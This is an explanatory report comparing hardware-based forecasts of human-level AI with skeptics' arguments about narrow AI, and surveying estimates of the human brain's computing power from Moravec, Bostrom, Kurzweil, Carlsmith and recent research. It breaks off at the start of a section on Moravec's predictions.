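# Brain-level hardware and narrow AI: two views of how soon machines will surpass human intelligence

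## What do the two camps claim?

Since the 1950s, researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) have disagreed about how soon a computer will match people at everything, not only at arithmetic or chess. One camp, which this report calls the hardware-parity camp, expects human-level AI to follow when computers can do as much processing per second as a human brain, and machines much smarter than people to follow soon after that. The other camp, the narrow-task skeptics, thinks that neither faster computers nor AI's successes help much in predicting the date, because the successes have come on separate, well-defined tasks. Some people hold opinions from both camps.

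### The terms

A narrow AI system is competent only at the tasks it was built or trained for. The usual example is Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 with chips that could only evaluate chess positions. General intelligence (in a machine, artificial general intelligence or AGI) is the ability to learn and perform most cognitive tasks that people can, including unfamiliar ones. Goertzel (2023), in *Generative AI vs. AGI*, writes that when the task or setting changes a little, a person usually has to reprogram a narrow system, whereas people adapt by themselves. Goertzel, an AI researcher who helped to popularize the term AGI, admits that the field has no agreed definition of it, but this doesn't trouble him much because biologists also work without a precise definition of life.

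Human-level AI means a machine whose general intelligence at least equals a person's. The term is slightly misleading, because computers already multiply large numbers far better than anyone alive, so a machine that matched people in every respect would be well ahead in several. Goertzel prefers "human-capable" for that reason. *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom, 1998) defines superintelligence as an intellect that far outdoes the best human minds at nearly everything, from scientific invention to good judgment and dealing with other people. This definition excludes companies and the scientific community, which can do things no individual can but are not intellects. The scientific community, for example, cannot hold a real-time conversation.

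Compute is the amount of calculation that an AI system uses or has available. One FLOP is one arithmetic operation on two numbers, and FLOP/s is the number of these a machine does per second. Older forecasts use MIPS, or millions of instructions per second. An instruction is a very basic step, such as adding two ten-digit numbers. A $1,099 laptop did about 10,000 MIPS in 2008, according to the roboticist Hans Moravec in Scientific American's *Rise of the Robots* (2008). An instruction is not quite the same as a FLOP, but the difference hardly matters here because estimates of the brain's capacity differ by three orders of magnitude (factors of ten), or a factor of a thousand.

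Hardware parity is the point at which a computer can do as much useful processing per second as a human brain. A predicted date for parity is of little use unless it specifies the computer's price. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) estimated that the largest supercomputers of the day, which cost tens of millions of dollars each, were within a factor of a hundred of parity, and he expected their successors to pass it within a decade. But he thought nobody would use such an expensive machine to imitate one person when millions of people were available for less. He therefore focused on when a human-equivalent computer would cost about $1,000, which he predicted would happen in the 2020s.

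### The argument from hardware

Moravec, at Carnegie Mellon University, began estimating the brain's computing power in the 1970s and revised his figures for thirty years. Ray Kurzweil, an inventor who worked on speech recognition, and Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, published their own versions around the turn of the century. The details vary, but the three share four premises:

1. The human brain has a processing capacity that researchers can measure, at least roughly.
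2. Computers will reach that capacity, at a stated price, by a date that forecasters can predict from the past growth of hardware.
3. Software that makes the hardware as capable as a brain will follow.
4. Once AI reaches human level, it will soon go beyond it.

If all four are true, human-level AI arrives not long after hardware parity, and superintelligence not long after that.

On the first premise, the three men's estimates run from 10¹⁴ operations per second (Moravec's figure and the bottom of Bostrom's range) to 10¹⁷ (the top of Bostrom's range). Moravec acknowledged in Scientific American that the argument depends on two philosophical propositions, that biological structure and behavior arise entirely from physical law and that a computer can simulate that law. He saw no good evidence against either, but estimates of computer speed will not persuade someone who rejects one of them.

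Because the second premise assumes exponential growth, a thousandfold disagreement about the brain's computing power shifts the forecast by only ten to fifteen years. A thousandfold increase in computer speed takes ten doublings, at one every twelve to eighteen months. A tenfold increase takes log₂ 10, or about 3.3, doublings, which is 3.3 to five years. Kurzweil, in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, likewise says that errors of orders of magnitude in his own estimate of 2 × 10¹⁶ would shift the date by relatively few years. An end to the doubling would be a more serious problem for the forecast. Bostrom trusted Moore's law, which he took as a doubling of processor speed every eighteen months, for only about fifteen years from 1997. Kurzweil was more confident, because calculation per dollar had kept growing through four changes of technology, from the electromechanical machines of the 1890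 US census to the integrated circuit, and he expected a fifth change to keep it growing.

This camp accepts that hardware alone is not enough, though critics often accuse it of forgetting software. Bostrom writes that "superintelligence requires software as well as hardware", and Kurzweil calls hardware capacity "a necessary but not sufficient condition". Moravec agreed that AI would also need data, experiment and accumulated knowledge. Each still had to explain why the software should be ready in time, and they gave different reasons.

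Moravec argued from history. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) recalls that his adviser John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, thought existing computers were fast enough and that the field lacked only some theoretical breakthroughs, "humorously 2 Newtons and 3 Einsteins". Moravec thought the opposite, that computers were too slow. Between 1960 and 1990 computers in general became a hundred thousand times more powerful, but tight budgets kept AI programs at about 1 MIPS. In the 1990s AI programs got hundreds of MIPS, and within a few years programs were recognizing speech and robots were driving across the country.

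In *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (1998), the economist Robin Hanson was not sure that this history generalized. He pointed out that many AI researchers had avoided chess, vision and speech because processing power was so obviously the limit there. They had chosen problems limited by how much a program knew, and faster machines would not necessarily help with those. Moravec partly agreed. He replied that other bottlenecks would appear if a few researchers were given 100 trillion operations per second overnight, but that "under current circumstances" computer power set the pace of progress.

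Moravec then built a toy model. He assumed that human-level AI needs 10⁸ MIPS, that a workstation costing $100,000 a year starts at 100 MIPS, and that the price of computing halves every year. A thousand researchers with a workstation each would have enough computing power in year 20. Ten researchers, each with a supercomputer costing $10 million a year, would have it in year 14, but Moravec doubted that ten people could do enough trial and error in that time. He did think the total amount needed was manageable, since evolution had produced natural intelligence in no more than about 10¹⁸ "survival experiments". He was therefore claiming that hardware determines how fast a large community of people who are already trying things makes progress, which is a good deal weaker than claiming that fast hardware produces intelligence.

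Kurzweil's reason was that engineers can copy the brain. In Edge's *One Half an Argument*, a reply to a critic, he expected detailed models of the brain's several hundred regions within thirty years, because the tools for scanning it were improving exponentially. In *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, the research group AI Impacts identifies a gap in the version of this argument in his 2005 book. It says he gives grounds for thinking that understanding of the brain will grow fast "in some sense", but neither compares that growth with the growth of hardware nor measures it in years. In the Edge reply, he estimated that the productivity of software developers doubles about every six years and the price-performance of processors about every year, which over thirty years is a 32-fold gain against a billionfold one. Kurzweil would answer that the relevant trend is brain scanning, which he estimated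 was doubling every year. He may be right, but researchers could have much more detailed scans of the brain and still not understand how it works.

Bostrom based his argument on the brain's flexibility. When experimenters rerouted visual signals into the hearing region of newborn ferrets' brains, that region became sensitive to visual features. Bostrom took this and similar findings to mean that the cortex starts out as a fairly general learning device, with perhaps two or three learning rules, so neuroscientists would need to discover rather little before programmers could imitate it. He offered fifteen years as "a wild guess". He said he would be proved wrong if each mental function depended on its own complicated inborn wiring, which would make the software unexpectedly hard to write.

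Bostrom and Kurzweil both support the fourth premise by pointing to advantages machines have over people. One machine can copy what another has learned, and an AI on a chip twice as fast thinks twice as fast. Bostrom adds that AIs would help build better AIs.

The three differ a lot in confidence. Kurzweil writes that a computer at human level "will necessarily soar past it". He has long given 2029 as the date for human-level AI, and he still stood by it in September 2026, as the Hungarian news site ma.hu reported in *2045-re milliószorosára nőhet az emberi intelligencia egy neves jövőkutató szerint*. Bostrom set out "the case for" superintelligence by 2033, but in a 2008 postscript he put its probability below 50 percent. Moravec stated in Scientific American what would refute him. If his assumption is wrong, people will someday find particular animal or human skills that robots still lack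 even with enough computer power to match the whole brain.

### The argument from narrow tasks

The skeptics whose names come up most are the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, the psychologist Gary Marcus and the roboticist Rodney Brooks. They never wrote a joint statement, and they do not agree on everything. In the same form as the hardware argument, their case goes roughly like this:

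1. AI has succeeded on narrow tasks.
2. Success on a narrow task need not lie on any path to general ability.
3. Faster hardware does not by itself supply whatever general ability requires.

Therefore neither AI's successes nor the growth of computing power shows that general intelligence is near.

Versions of the argument that leave out the third premise are incomplete, because facts about chess programs don't show what hardware can or cannot do. The skeptics can easily add the premise, since Moravec, Kurzweil and Bostrom all accept it.

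The second premise is the contentious one. In *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, Mitchell (2021) lists Deep Blue, IBM's question-answering program Watson and the language generator GPT-3 as systems that people hailed as first steps towards general AI. Dreyfus called this habit the first-step fallacy, the mistake of treating any success on a narrow task as progress along a continuous path to general intelligence. Mitchell also borrows an example from Marcus. Researchers at Google DeepMind called the board game Go one of "the most challenging of domains", but that describes its difficulty for people. Charades, which children play, takes acting, language and a grasp of what other players are thinking, and in 2021 Mitchell judged it far beyond any AI.

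Moravec imagined human abilities as a landscape, with arithmetic in the lowlands, chess and theorem-proving in the foothills, and hand-eye coordination and social interaction on the peaks. Computer performance is a flood slowly rising over all of it. If he is right, success in the foothills is evidence about the peaks, because the same rise in performance will reach both. Skeptics doubt that a single level of performance determines which abilities machines can match. Goertzel reports that AI researchers are far from a consensus on whether narrow and general AI are continuous, and he believes that building one is qualitatively different from building the other.

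Even the first premise is less simple than it was in Deep Blue's day. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can write, translate, program and answer questions on almost any subject. Goertzel still classed the models of 2023 as narrow, but he needed a different term, "closed-scope", meaning that their range is broad compared with any one person's but limited to the kinds of task that people had already put on the Internet. A critic could fairly reply that this kind of narrowness is very different from being able to play only chess.

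The skeptical argument doesn't imply a date for AGI, even if every premise is true. It removes a reason for thinking that AGI is near without giving a reason for thinking that it is far. Accordingly, the skeptics' own estimates vary widely. In IEEE Spectrum's *Human-Level AI Is Right Around the Corner—or Hundreds of Years Away* (2017), Marcus guessed that it would take 20 to 50 years for machines to read and reason about novel situations as fluently as people. Brooks answered "well over 100 years", but he had first rewritten the question to ask for machines both as intelligent and as conscious as humans.

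### Where the two are compatible

The skeptics question the evidence usually given for the hardware-parity camp's forecast. The forecast could come true even if that evidence is poor, so both camps can be right. A skeptic can also accept that the brain has a measurable capacity, that computers will match it on schedule, and that human-level AI would quickly improve itself, yet still doubt that the software will follow the hardware. AI Impacts likewise finds that Kurzweil and other commentators disagree mainly about how quickly people will understand how to write the software.

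Someone can consistently regard Deep Blue's victory as poor evidence about general intelligence and believe that AI advances mainly when compute gets cheaper. Moravec came close to holding both opinions. He told Hanson that McCarthy and the AI pioneers Allen Newell and Herbert Simon had made "a giant mistake" in hoping to reach full intelligence by reproducing only the conscious surface of human thought. He argued that most of what makes people clever is unconscious and takes vast processing power and stored knowledge. Mitchell quotes him approvingly on this point and on the observation now known as Moravec's paradox, that tasks hard for people are often easy for machines, and the reverse. Even if every important advance requires more compute, a forecaster might not be able to tell from any one advance how many remain.

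When human-level AI will arrive is also a separate question from how fast things will change afterward. Hanson told IEEE Spectrum that computers as capable as the brain were up to a century or so away if engineers managed to emulate brains (run working copies of them on computers), and two to four centuries away if not. But once such computers existed, he thought, the economy might double every month. Bostrom's considered position is also that the arrival date is uncertain and that rapid progress will follow, though his dates are earlier. Marcus said that the techniques of 2017 were too weak for hard problems in language and common sense, but that with better ones "the sky will be the limit". Human-level AI could also arrive soon and then improve slowly.

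*Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) divides the debate differently, into "transformationalists", who largely take for granted that AI could soon reach AGI and thereby remake society, and "skeptics", who doubt that it can or will meet those expectations. Each group has a strong and a weak form. Kurzweil is a strong transformationalist because he treats the outcome as inevitable, and Bostrom is a weak one because he treats it as likely. The skeptics include economists who doubt that AI will raise productivity much in the next ten years, a question on which Dreyfus's argument has no bearing. Hanson fits neither group well because he expects the transformation, but not soon.

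## How much computing power does the human brain have?

Anyone who uses the speed of computers to predict when human-level AI will arrive needs an estimate of the brain's speed. Nobody can measure that speed directly, because neurons do not add and multiply numbers the way a chip does. An estimate in FLOP/s is the speed of a computer that could do the brain's work with the right software.

Most estimates start from the same facts. The brain has about 100 billion neurons, cells that signal to one another with brief electrical pulses called spikes. A spike travels along a fiber to junctions called synapses, where it can release chemicals that make the next neuron more or less likely to fire. An average neuron has 1,000 to 10,000 synapses, which makes 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ in the whole brain. These synapse figures come from *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020),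 a long study that Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher by training, wrote for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy after consulting more than 30 experts.

### Moravec's estimate from the retina

Moravec began with a piece of nerve tissue whose job he thought he could already program. The retina, a thin layer at the back of the eye, sends its output to the rest of the brain through about a million fibers. In Moravec's description, each fiber reports edges or movement in one patch of the image, and the retina gets through about ten whole images a second. Robot vision programs needed about 100 instructions to detect one edge or movement. For the retina, that gives:

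10⁶ detections × 100 instructions × 10 per second = 10⁹ instructions per second (1,000 MIPS)

The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so for the whole brain:

10⁹ × 10⁵ = 10¹⁴ instructions per second (100 million MIPS)

Grace (2015), writing for AI Impacts, converts this to about 3 × 10¹³ FLOP/s, using the typical relation between the two measures in real computers.

Moravec's factor of 100,000 depends on his choice of what to scale by. He gives the retina 100 million neurons and the brain 100 billion, so scaling by neurons would have given a factor of only 1,000 and a total of 10¹². Carlsmith's shorter account, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain* (2020), lists mass, volume, neurons, synapses and energy use as possible measures for scaling. These give factors from 10³ to 10⁶, so the same retina figure leads to estimates from 10¹²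 to 10¹⁵ for the brain.

Moravec's total works out at 1,000 instructions per neuron per second. He conceded that this was probably too few to simulate a real neuron, which can fire 1,000 precisely timed spikes in a second, but he had in mind very efficient programs that reproduce what groups of a thousand neurons do together. Bostrom pointed out that researchers have to know what the groups do before they can write such programs. If they can learn that only by first building a whole artificial brain, they will have to build it without the saving in computing power. The 10¹⁴ figure is therefore an estimate for engineers who already understand the brain quite well.

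### The chess check

Moravec also used chess to check his retina-based estimate of 100 million MIPS. Deep Blue's special-purpose chips processed chess moves as fast as a general-purpose computer running at 3 million MIPS would have, though the machine managed only about 1,000 MIPS on other tasks. Because Deep Blue and Kasparov were nearly equal in strength, Moravec inferred that Kasparov was applying the equivalent of about 3 million MIPS to chess, or roughly 1/30 of the estimate. He thought it plausible that the best player in history could use his brain that efficiently on such an unnatural problem, and he counted this result as support for the estimate.

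But nobody had measured the 1/30, the fraction of the brain's capacity that a champion can usefully apply to chess. If B is the capacity and e is the fraction, we can infer from the match at most that B × e = 3 million MIPS, and we can't calculate B without knowing e. The brain does about 10¹³ instructions per second if e is 1/3, and about 10¹⁶ if e is 1/3,000. Moravec picked the value of e that his estimate of B required and then judged it reasonable.

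This sort of judgment seems unreliable, given Moravec's own numbers. He puts people's ability at general-purpose calculation below a millionth of a MIPS, which is less than one part in 100 trillion of his estimate for the brain. Our efficiency at tasks that evolution did not prepare us for can evidently be extremely low, and it is hard to say where chess falls between that level and full efficiency. Moravec also had to assume that good chess takes about as much processing as Deep Blue's program used. A more efficient program would have played equally well with fewer instructions, and the same match would then have implied a smaller capacity for the brain.

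The chess comparison shows that 10¹⁴ is not absurd, but it would fit a figure ten times lower or a hundred times higher nearly as well. It therefore adds very little to the estimate from the retina.

### Counting signals at synapses

Bostrom took a different route and multiplied up the signals that pass between neurons:

10¹¹ neurons × 5 × 10³ synapses each × 10² signals per second × 5 bits per signal = 2.5 × 10¹⁷

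Bostrom counted each bit as one operation and got 10¹⁷ operations per second. He considered this close to an upper bound because the brain appears to be very redundant, with large pools of neurons often having to fire together for a signal to stand out from the noise. Moravec's figure is a thousand times lower, but Bostrom saw no reason to think that the retina is more redundant than the cortex. If anything, he expected it to be less redundant, since evolution has probably optimized simple jobs like finding edges more thoroughly than abstract thought.

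Kurzweil got his 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second from a similar multiplication, which Carlsmith recounts as 10¹⁴ connections times 200 calculations per second at each. In his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*, he settled on 10¹⁶ as enough to reproduce human intelligence. He allowed up to 10¹⁹ for a simulation detailed enough to capture one person's personality, assuming that each signal at a synapse might take 1,000 calculations.

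Carlsmith counts what he calls spikes through synapses, meaning the arrival of one spike at one synapse:

10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses × 0.1 to 1 spikes per second = 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ spikes through synapses per second

He then allows 1 to 100 FLOP for each, which gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. A single FLOP could be enough because, to a first approximation, a spike raises or lowers the receiving neuron's voltage by an amount that depends on the strength of the synapse, which a program can model with one addition. The upper figure of 100 covers a model in which the effect rises and fades over about 20 milliseconds, which takes roughly 40 FLOP, and leaves a margin for things neuroscientists may have missed.

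| | Synapses | Signals per synapse per second | Operations per signal | Total per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom | 5 × 10¹⁴ | 100 | 5 | 2.5 × 10¹⁷ |
| Kurzweil | 10¹⁴ | 200 | 1 | 2 × 10¹⁶ |
| Carlsmith, low | 10¹⁴ | 0.1 | 1 | 10¹³ |
| Carlsmith, high | 10¹⁵ | 1 | 100 | 10¹⁷ |

The biggest disagreement is about how often neurons fire. If only the firing rate is changed, to Carlsmith's 0.1 to 1 per second, Bostrom's calculation gives 2.5 × 10¹⁴ to 2.5 × 10¹⁵ instead of 2.5 × 10¹⁷. The lower figure is within a factor of three of Moravec's, so most of the thousandfold gap that Bostrom attributed to redundancy may be due to too high a firing rate. Carlsmith's top figure is close to Bostrom's only because it assumes a generous number of operations per spike, which makes up for the lower rate.

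The evidence favors the lower rate over an average of 100 spikes per second. Some neurons can exceed 100 in bursts, but recordings in living animals mostly show averages between 0.01 and 10. Even these averages may be too high, because electrodes tend to pick up the busiest cells. By one estimate, more than 90 percent of neurons in a cat's primary visual cortex hardly fire at all. The brain's energy supply sets a tighter limit. Carlsmith gives most weight to a 2003 calculation by the neuroscientist Peter Lennie, who put the average in the human cortex at 0.16 spikes per second. Lennie found that an average of 1.8 would take more energy than the whole brain normally uses, and an average of 13 more than the whole body uses. Several of the experts Carlsmith spoke to worked with 1 to 10 spikes per second, which would add as much as a factor of ten to his range.

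Some estimates still assume high firing rates. *High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain* (2025) puts the brain at 8.6 × 10¹⁶ to 1.72 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, which is what 86 billion neurons would need if each fired at its physical maximum of 1,000 to 2,000 times a second and each firing took 1,000 to 10,000 FLOP. With Carlsmith's firing rates, the same calculation gives roughly 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ FLOP/s.

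A low firing rate saves computation only if the computer can skip idle synapses. Many brain simulations update every synapse at every time step. With one-millisecond steps and one FLOP per synapse per step, 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses need 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, however seldom the neurons fire. Carlsmith admits that his decision to count spikes "is doing a lot of work". He treats the extra computation for idle synapses as an engineering problem, not as part of what the brain achieves, which seems right. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, estimate that a simulation needs several orders of magnitude less computation if it updates synapses only when a spike arrives. They add that few programs for graphics chips can do this yet, and that the saving shrinks in dense networks where many neurons are firing.

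Carlsmith separately allows 100 to 1,000,000 FLOP/s per neuron for computing whether it fires, which over 10¹¹ neurons is again 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. The top of that range is enough to run the Hodgkin-Huxley model, a set of equations for the electric currents through a neuron's membrane, which he expects many computational neuroscientists to consider more detailed than necessary. For learning, he guesses that 100 FLOP per spike through a synapse is plenty, though he calls this one of his largest uncertainties. The brain also uses slower chemical messengers and signals from glia, the cells that support neurons. These affect behavior, but he doubts that they would add much to the total because most of them act slowly or on whole groups of cells at once.

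### Carlsmith's other three methods

Carlsmith calls the count of spikes and synapses the mechanistic method and puts the most weight on it. He compares it with three others.

The functional method is Moravec's approach of scaling up from one part of the brain, which Carlsmith applies to the visual cortex as well as the retina. An image-recognition network called EfficientNet-B2 takes about 10⁹ FLOP to classify a picture, and people can recognize about ten pictures a second, so matching that rate takes 10¹⁰ FLOP/s. In his middle case, Carlsmith assumes that a network as good as a person would need 100 times more, or 10¹² FLOP/s, and that this kind of classification occupies 1 percent of the visual cortex, or between 1/10,000 and 1/1,000 of the whole brain. The whole brain then comes to 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ FLOP/s. His less demanding assumptions give 10¹³ FLOP/s, and his more demanding ones give 3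 × 10¹⁷. The agreement with the mechanistic range is mildly reassuring, but Carlsmith describes his values for the two unknowns as "very made-up", and choosing different ones could easily change the result.

The limit method uses Landauer's principle, which sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit of information. Ordinary FLOPs erase bits, so an ideal computer running on the brain's 20 watts could do only about 10²¹ to 10²² FLOP/s. The brain doesn't work by doing FLOPs, so this is not a firm ceiling on the computing power needed to imitate it. In principle, a digital computer could need a very large number of FLOPs to imitate a physical process that erases few bits. Several of Carlsmith's experts were nevertheless confident that the true requirement is far below the limit.

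The communication method compares how fast brains and computers move information. AI Impacts estimated that the brain passes 2 × 10¹³ to 6 × 10¹⁴ signals along its connections per second. Eight leading supercomputers had 500 to 600 FLOP/s for each signal they could pass per second, which would put the brain at 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. Paul Christiano, an adviser to Open Philanthropy, made a looser comparison with a single V100, a graphics chip that costs about $10,000 and does 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. He judged the brain's communication to be no better than the chip's, which would suggest 10¹⁴ FLOP/s or less for the brain. The two estimates differ by at least a factor of 100. Carlsmith did not vet either, and there is no obvious reason for a brain to have the same ratio of calculation to communication as a supercomputer.

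Carlsmith concludes that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to do any cognitive task the brain can do, given the right software. He puts the chance that more than 10²¹ FLOP/s is required below 10 percent. These are the judgments of a careful non-specialist, and he stresses that neuroscientists have reached no consensus. They are also estimates of how much computing power would be enough, which may be more than the minimum needed. He compares the exercise to counting the bricks in an existing bridge. If the bridge has 100,000 bricks, then that many are enough to build one, but a better designer might manage with fewer.

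The range from 10¹⁵ to 10²¹ spans a factor of a million, or 20 to 30 years of progress at the doubling times the hardware-parity camp assumes. This disagreement about the brain barely weakens the hardware argument if Carlsmith's main estimate is about right, but if the unlikely high figures are right, the forecasts are off by about as many years as Moravec and Kurzweil were looking ahead in the 1990s.

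### Simulating the brain in detail

In 2008, Bostrom and his Oxford colleague Anders Sandberg worked on the much more demanding goal of emulating a whole human brain. The computing power required depends on how much biological detail the emulation needs. In an informal poll at a workshop, participants expected the necessary level of detail to fall somewhere between a network of spiking neurons (10¹⁸ FLOP/s) and a model that tracks both the electrical behavior within each neuron and the chemicals involved in metabolism (10²⁵). A model of the electrical behavior alone would need 10²². According to Carlsmith, the full list runs from 10¹⁵ for a model of whole populations of neurons to 10⁴³ for one that follows single molecules. He warns that the workshop's participants were hardly a random sample. Grace calculated that, at 2015 prices, the computing would cost about $3 an hour for Moravec's estimate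 and $1 trillion an hour for the chemical model.

The emulation figures are higher mainly because an emulation has to reproduce the process inside the brain, whereas Moravec and Carlsmith estimate the computing power needed only to match its performance. Engineers who understood how the brain solves its problems could write efficient programs and might need only 10¹⁴ or 10¹⁵ operations per second. Those who copied a scanned brain without understanding it would need considerably more, because they would not know what to leave out. The date of hardware parity therefore depends on how the software is obtained. Kurzweil expects detailed brain scans to supply it, but his 10¹⁶ is enough only if researchers also learn from the scans which details they can ignore.

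### Is the retina too simple, or a neuron too complex?

Neuroscientists have found that the retina does more than detect edges and movement. It can also anticipate where a moving object will be, signal when an expected flash doesn't appear, and adapt to different light levels. Moravec's 10⁹ instructions per second is therefore too low for a complete artificial retina, at least if each detection takes 100 instructions.

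Carlsmith considered how much too low Moravec's figure might be. Researchers have trained deep neural networks to predict when the retina's output cells will fire. Scaled up to a million cells, these networks would need about 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, at least ten thousand times Moravec's figure. Multiplying this range by the same factors of 10³ to 10⁶ gives an estimate of 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ FLOP/s for the whole brain.

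Carlsmith treats this as only weak evidence that his range is too low, for two reasons. The retina is more specialized than most of the brain and changes less with experience, so it may be a poor sample. The researchers also built their networks to predict well, not to minimize computation. Much simpler models can predict nearly as well. In a 2016 talk that Carlsmith cites, the neuroscientist Markus Meister reported a simple model whose predictions for a natural movie had an 80 percent correlation with the cells' responses. The cells' responses to repeated showings of the movie correlated with each other at only 85 to 90 percent, so a better model would have little left to explain. This suggests that the upper end of 10²⁰ depends heavily on the choice of network, though it does not prove that simple models are good enough everywhere.

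A more serious worry is that individual neurons may do much more than add up their inputs. Signals reach a neuron through dendrites, branches that can produce their own spikes and combine inputs in complicated ways. Carlsmith describes a 2020 experiment in which Beniaguev and colleagues trained a network to imitate a detailed simulation of one cortical neuron, millisecond by millisecond. The network needed seven layers and about 10 million multiply-and-add steps per simulated millisecond. That is 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s for one cell, or 2 × 10²¹ FLOP/s for 10¹¹ cells. When they removed the effects of one kind of receptor from the simulated neuron, a far smaller network with a single hidden layer was enough.

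One objection is that imitating something can take more computation than the thing itself performs. Meteorologists need a supercomputer to predict a hurricane, for example, even though a hurricane cannot do a supercomputer's work. Beniaguev and colleagues called their figure an upper bound and thought a smaller network might well be enough. They suggested a direct test: teaching a living neuron a task that requires this kind of network, such as recognizing handwritten digits. Carlsmith says success would be very strong evidence for high estimates.

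Dario Amodei, an adviser on Carlsmith's project and now the head of the AI company Anthropic, suggested a reason to expect dendrites to add little computation. Suppose a neuron adds up 1,000 inputs and applies one further function to the sum, which takes 10 FLOP. The total is 1,010 FLOP. If ten dendritic branches each do the same for 100 inputs and the cell body combines the ten results, the total rises only to 1,120. Because dendrites branch like a tree, a neuron cannot have more branches than inputs, and in this example the total can never rise more than about elevenfold. But this argument assumes that the computer is already doing work for every input at every time step. If it does nothing at most synapses most of the time, as in Carlsmith's main estimate, and still has to update hundreds of branches every millisecond, dendrites could increase the computation a hundredfold or more. Carlsmith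 considers them the largest uncertainty about what determines when neurons fire.

Estimates built up from the brain's parts can also be far too high. Carlsmith imagines applying the mechanistic method to a V100 chip without knowing how the chip works. It has about 2 × 10¹⁰ transistors and runs at about 10⁹ cycles per second, so one FLOP per transistor per cycle would give 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s. The chip actually performs about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, so the estimate is 200,000 times too high. The method could overestimate the brain's computing power too. In local networks of thousands of neurons, recorded activity often varies in only about ten independent ways, so a program might be able to replace the whole group with something much simpler. Carlsmith finds the arguments for an estimate below the range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s stronger than those for one above it. His case that the overestimate could be large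 is more convincing than his case that it is likely, since nobody yet knows which groups of neurons a programmer could safely simplify.

### Memory and the meaning of "equivalent"

A computer needs memory as well as FLOP/s. Moravec and Bostrom both thought they could concentrate on speed because memory had always grown in step with it, at about one byte for every operation per second. Moravec found the same ratio in the brain. If each of its 100 trillion synapses stores one byte, the brain holds 10¹⁴ bytes, which matches his estimate of 10¹⁴ instructions per second.

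Supercomputers no longer maintain that ratio of memory to processing speed. Zanichelli and colleagues compare Japan's Earth Simulator in 2004 with El Capitan, a US supercomputer from 2024. Processing speed rose about 42,400-fold but memory only 540-fold, which leaves El Capitan with about 0.003 bytes for each operation per second. Connections between chips have improved even more slowly than memory. They conclude that memory and communication, rather than processing speed, are now the main hardware obstacles to simulating a mammal's brain. A machine with 10¹⁵ FLOP/s might therefore fall short of a brain in practice even if Carlsmith's number is exactly right.

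The word "equivalent" causes trouble too. Carlsmith asks how many bricks are equivalent to a steel bridge, a question with no answer until someone says what the bricks are for. A claim that some number of FLOP/s is equivalent to a brain could refer to:

- the least computation that would do the brain's tasks by any method at all
- the computation needed to do them in a brain-like way
- the computation needed by software that people could realistically find or train
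- the brain's rating if engineers measured it as they would measure a computer

Moravec and Kurzweil seem mostly to have meant the least computation that any method would need to do what the brain does. Studying the brain cannot establish that minimum, because evolution may not have found the most efficient method. The most useful figure for predicting when human-level AI will arrive would be the computation needed by software that people can find, but that depends on how good AI researchers are, which neuroscience does not measure.

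### Research from 2025 and 2026

Recent work has not narrowed the range much. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) adopts Carlsmith's figure of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of automation, also starts from his figure but raises it to about 3 × 10¹⁶, give or take a factor of 100, on the grounds that brains are unusually efficient. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) uses 10¹⁶ and reports that estimates in the literature run from 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁷, with no canonical answer. These papers do not independently confirm Carlsmith's estimate, since two of them rely on it.

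New findings about neurons mostly suggest higher estimates of the brain's computing power. *Enhanced information processing in the human neocortex* reports that one common type of human cortical neuron has about 11.6 millimeters of dendrite, compared with 5.5 in rodents. *Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons* describes a comparison, similar to the one by Beniaguev and colleagues, in which deep networks of every depth tried imitated a model of a human neuron less accurately than a model of a rat neuron. Estimates based on rodent neurons could therefore be too low for humans. However, neither finding provides a new estimate for the whole brain, and longer dendrites do not necessarily mean proportionally more useful computation.

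Dendrites may reduce the amount of communication needed between neurons. *Dendritic nonlinearities mitigate communication costs* compares artificial networks with and without dendrites that use the same amount of computation. A layer of eight simple neurons with eight inputs each has 64 connections. So does a layer of four neurons with four branches each and four inputs per branch, but only four neurons send their results onward instead of eight. If real dendrites evolved partly to reduce communication between neurons, their complexity is less of a reason to raise the FLOP/s estimate.

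Zanichelli and colleagues call the hardware requirements for brain emulation "radically uncertain", because nobody knows how much biological detail a faithful copy needs. They calculated the requirements for a very simple model of the human brain and a moderately detailed one. Each would need a large cluster of graphics chips, but no larger than the biggest that AI companies have built. Neither model includes the long-term changes in synapses that would let it form new memories.

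They propose to reduce the uncertainty by studying small brains first. The roundworm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, and researchers have had a map of their connections since 1986, yet in 2020 Carlsmith could find no simulation that behaved like the real worm across a wide range of situations. By 2025 models could reproduce some specific behaviors. Researchers still lack the measurements they need of what each neuron does, but they have enough computing power, since a single modern graphics chip could simulate the whole worm. With complete data on a worm, a fish larva or a fly, they could remove details from a working simulation one at a time to see which ones the animal's behavior depends on.

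## When did computers reach that level, and did the software follow?

In 2005, supercomputers passed 10¹⁴ operations per second, the lowest of the hardware-parity camp's main estimates for the brain. Bostrom noted this in a postscript that October and added that general AI did not seem to have had any dramatic breakthrough in recent years. How much the lack of a breakthrough counts against the camp depends on what its members had forecast, and people disagree about what Moravec forecast.

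### What did Moravec predict?

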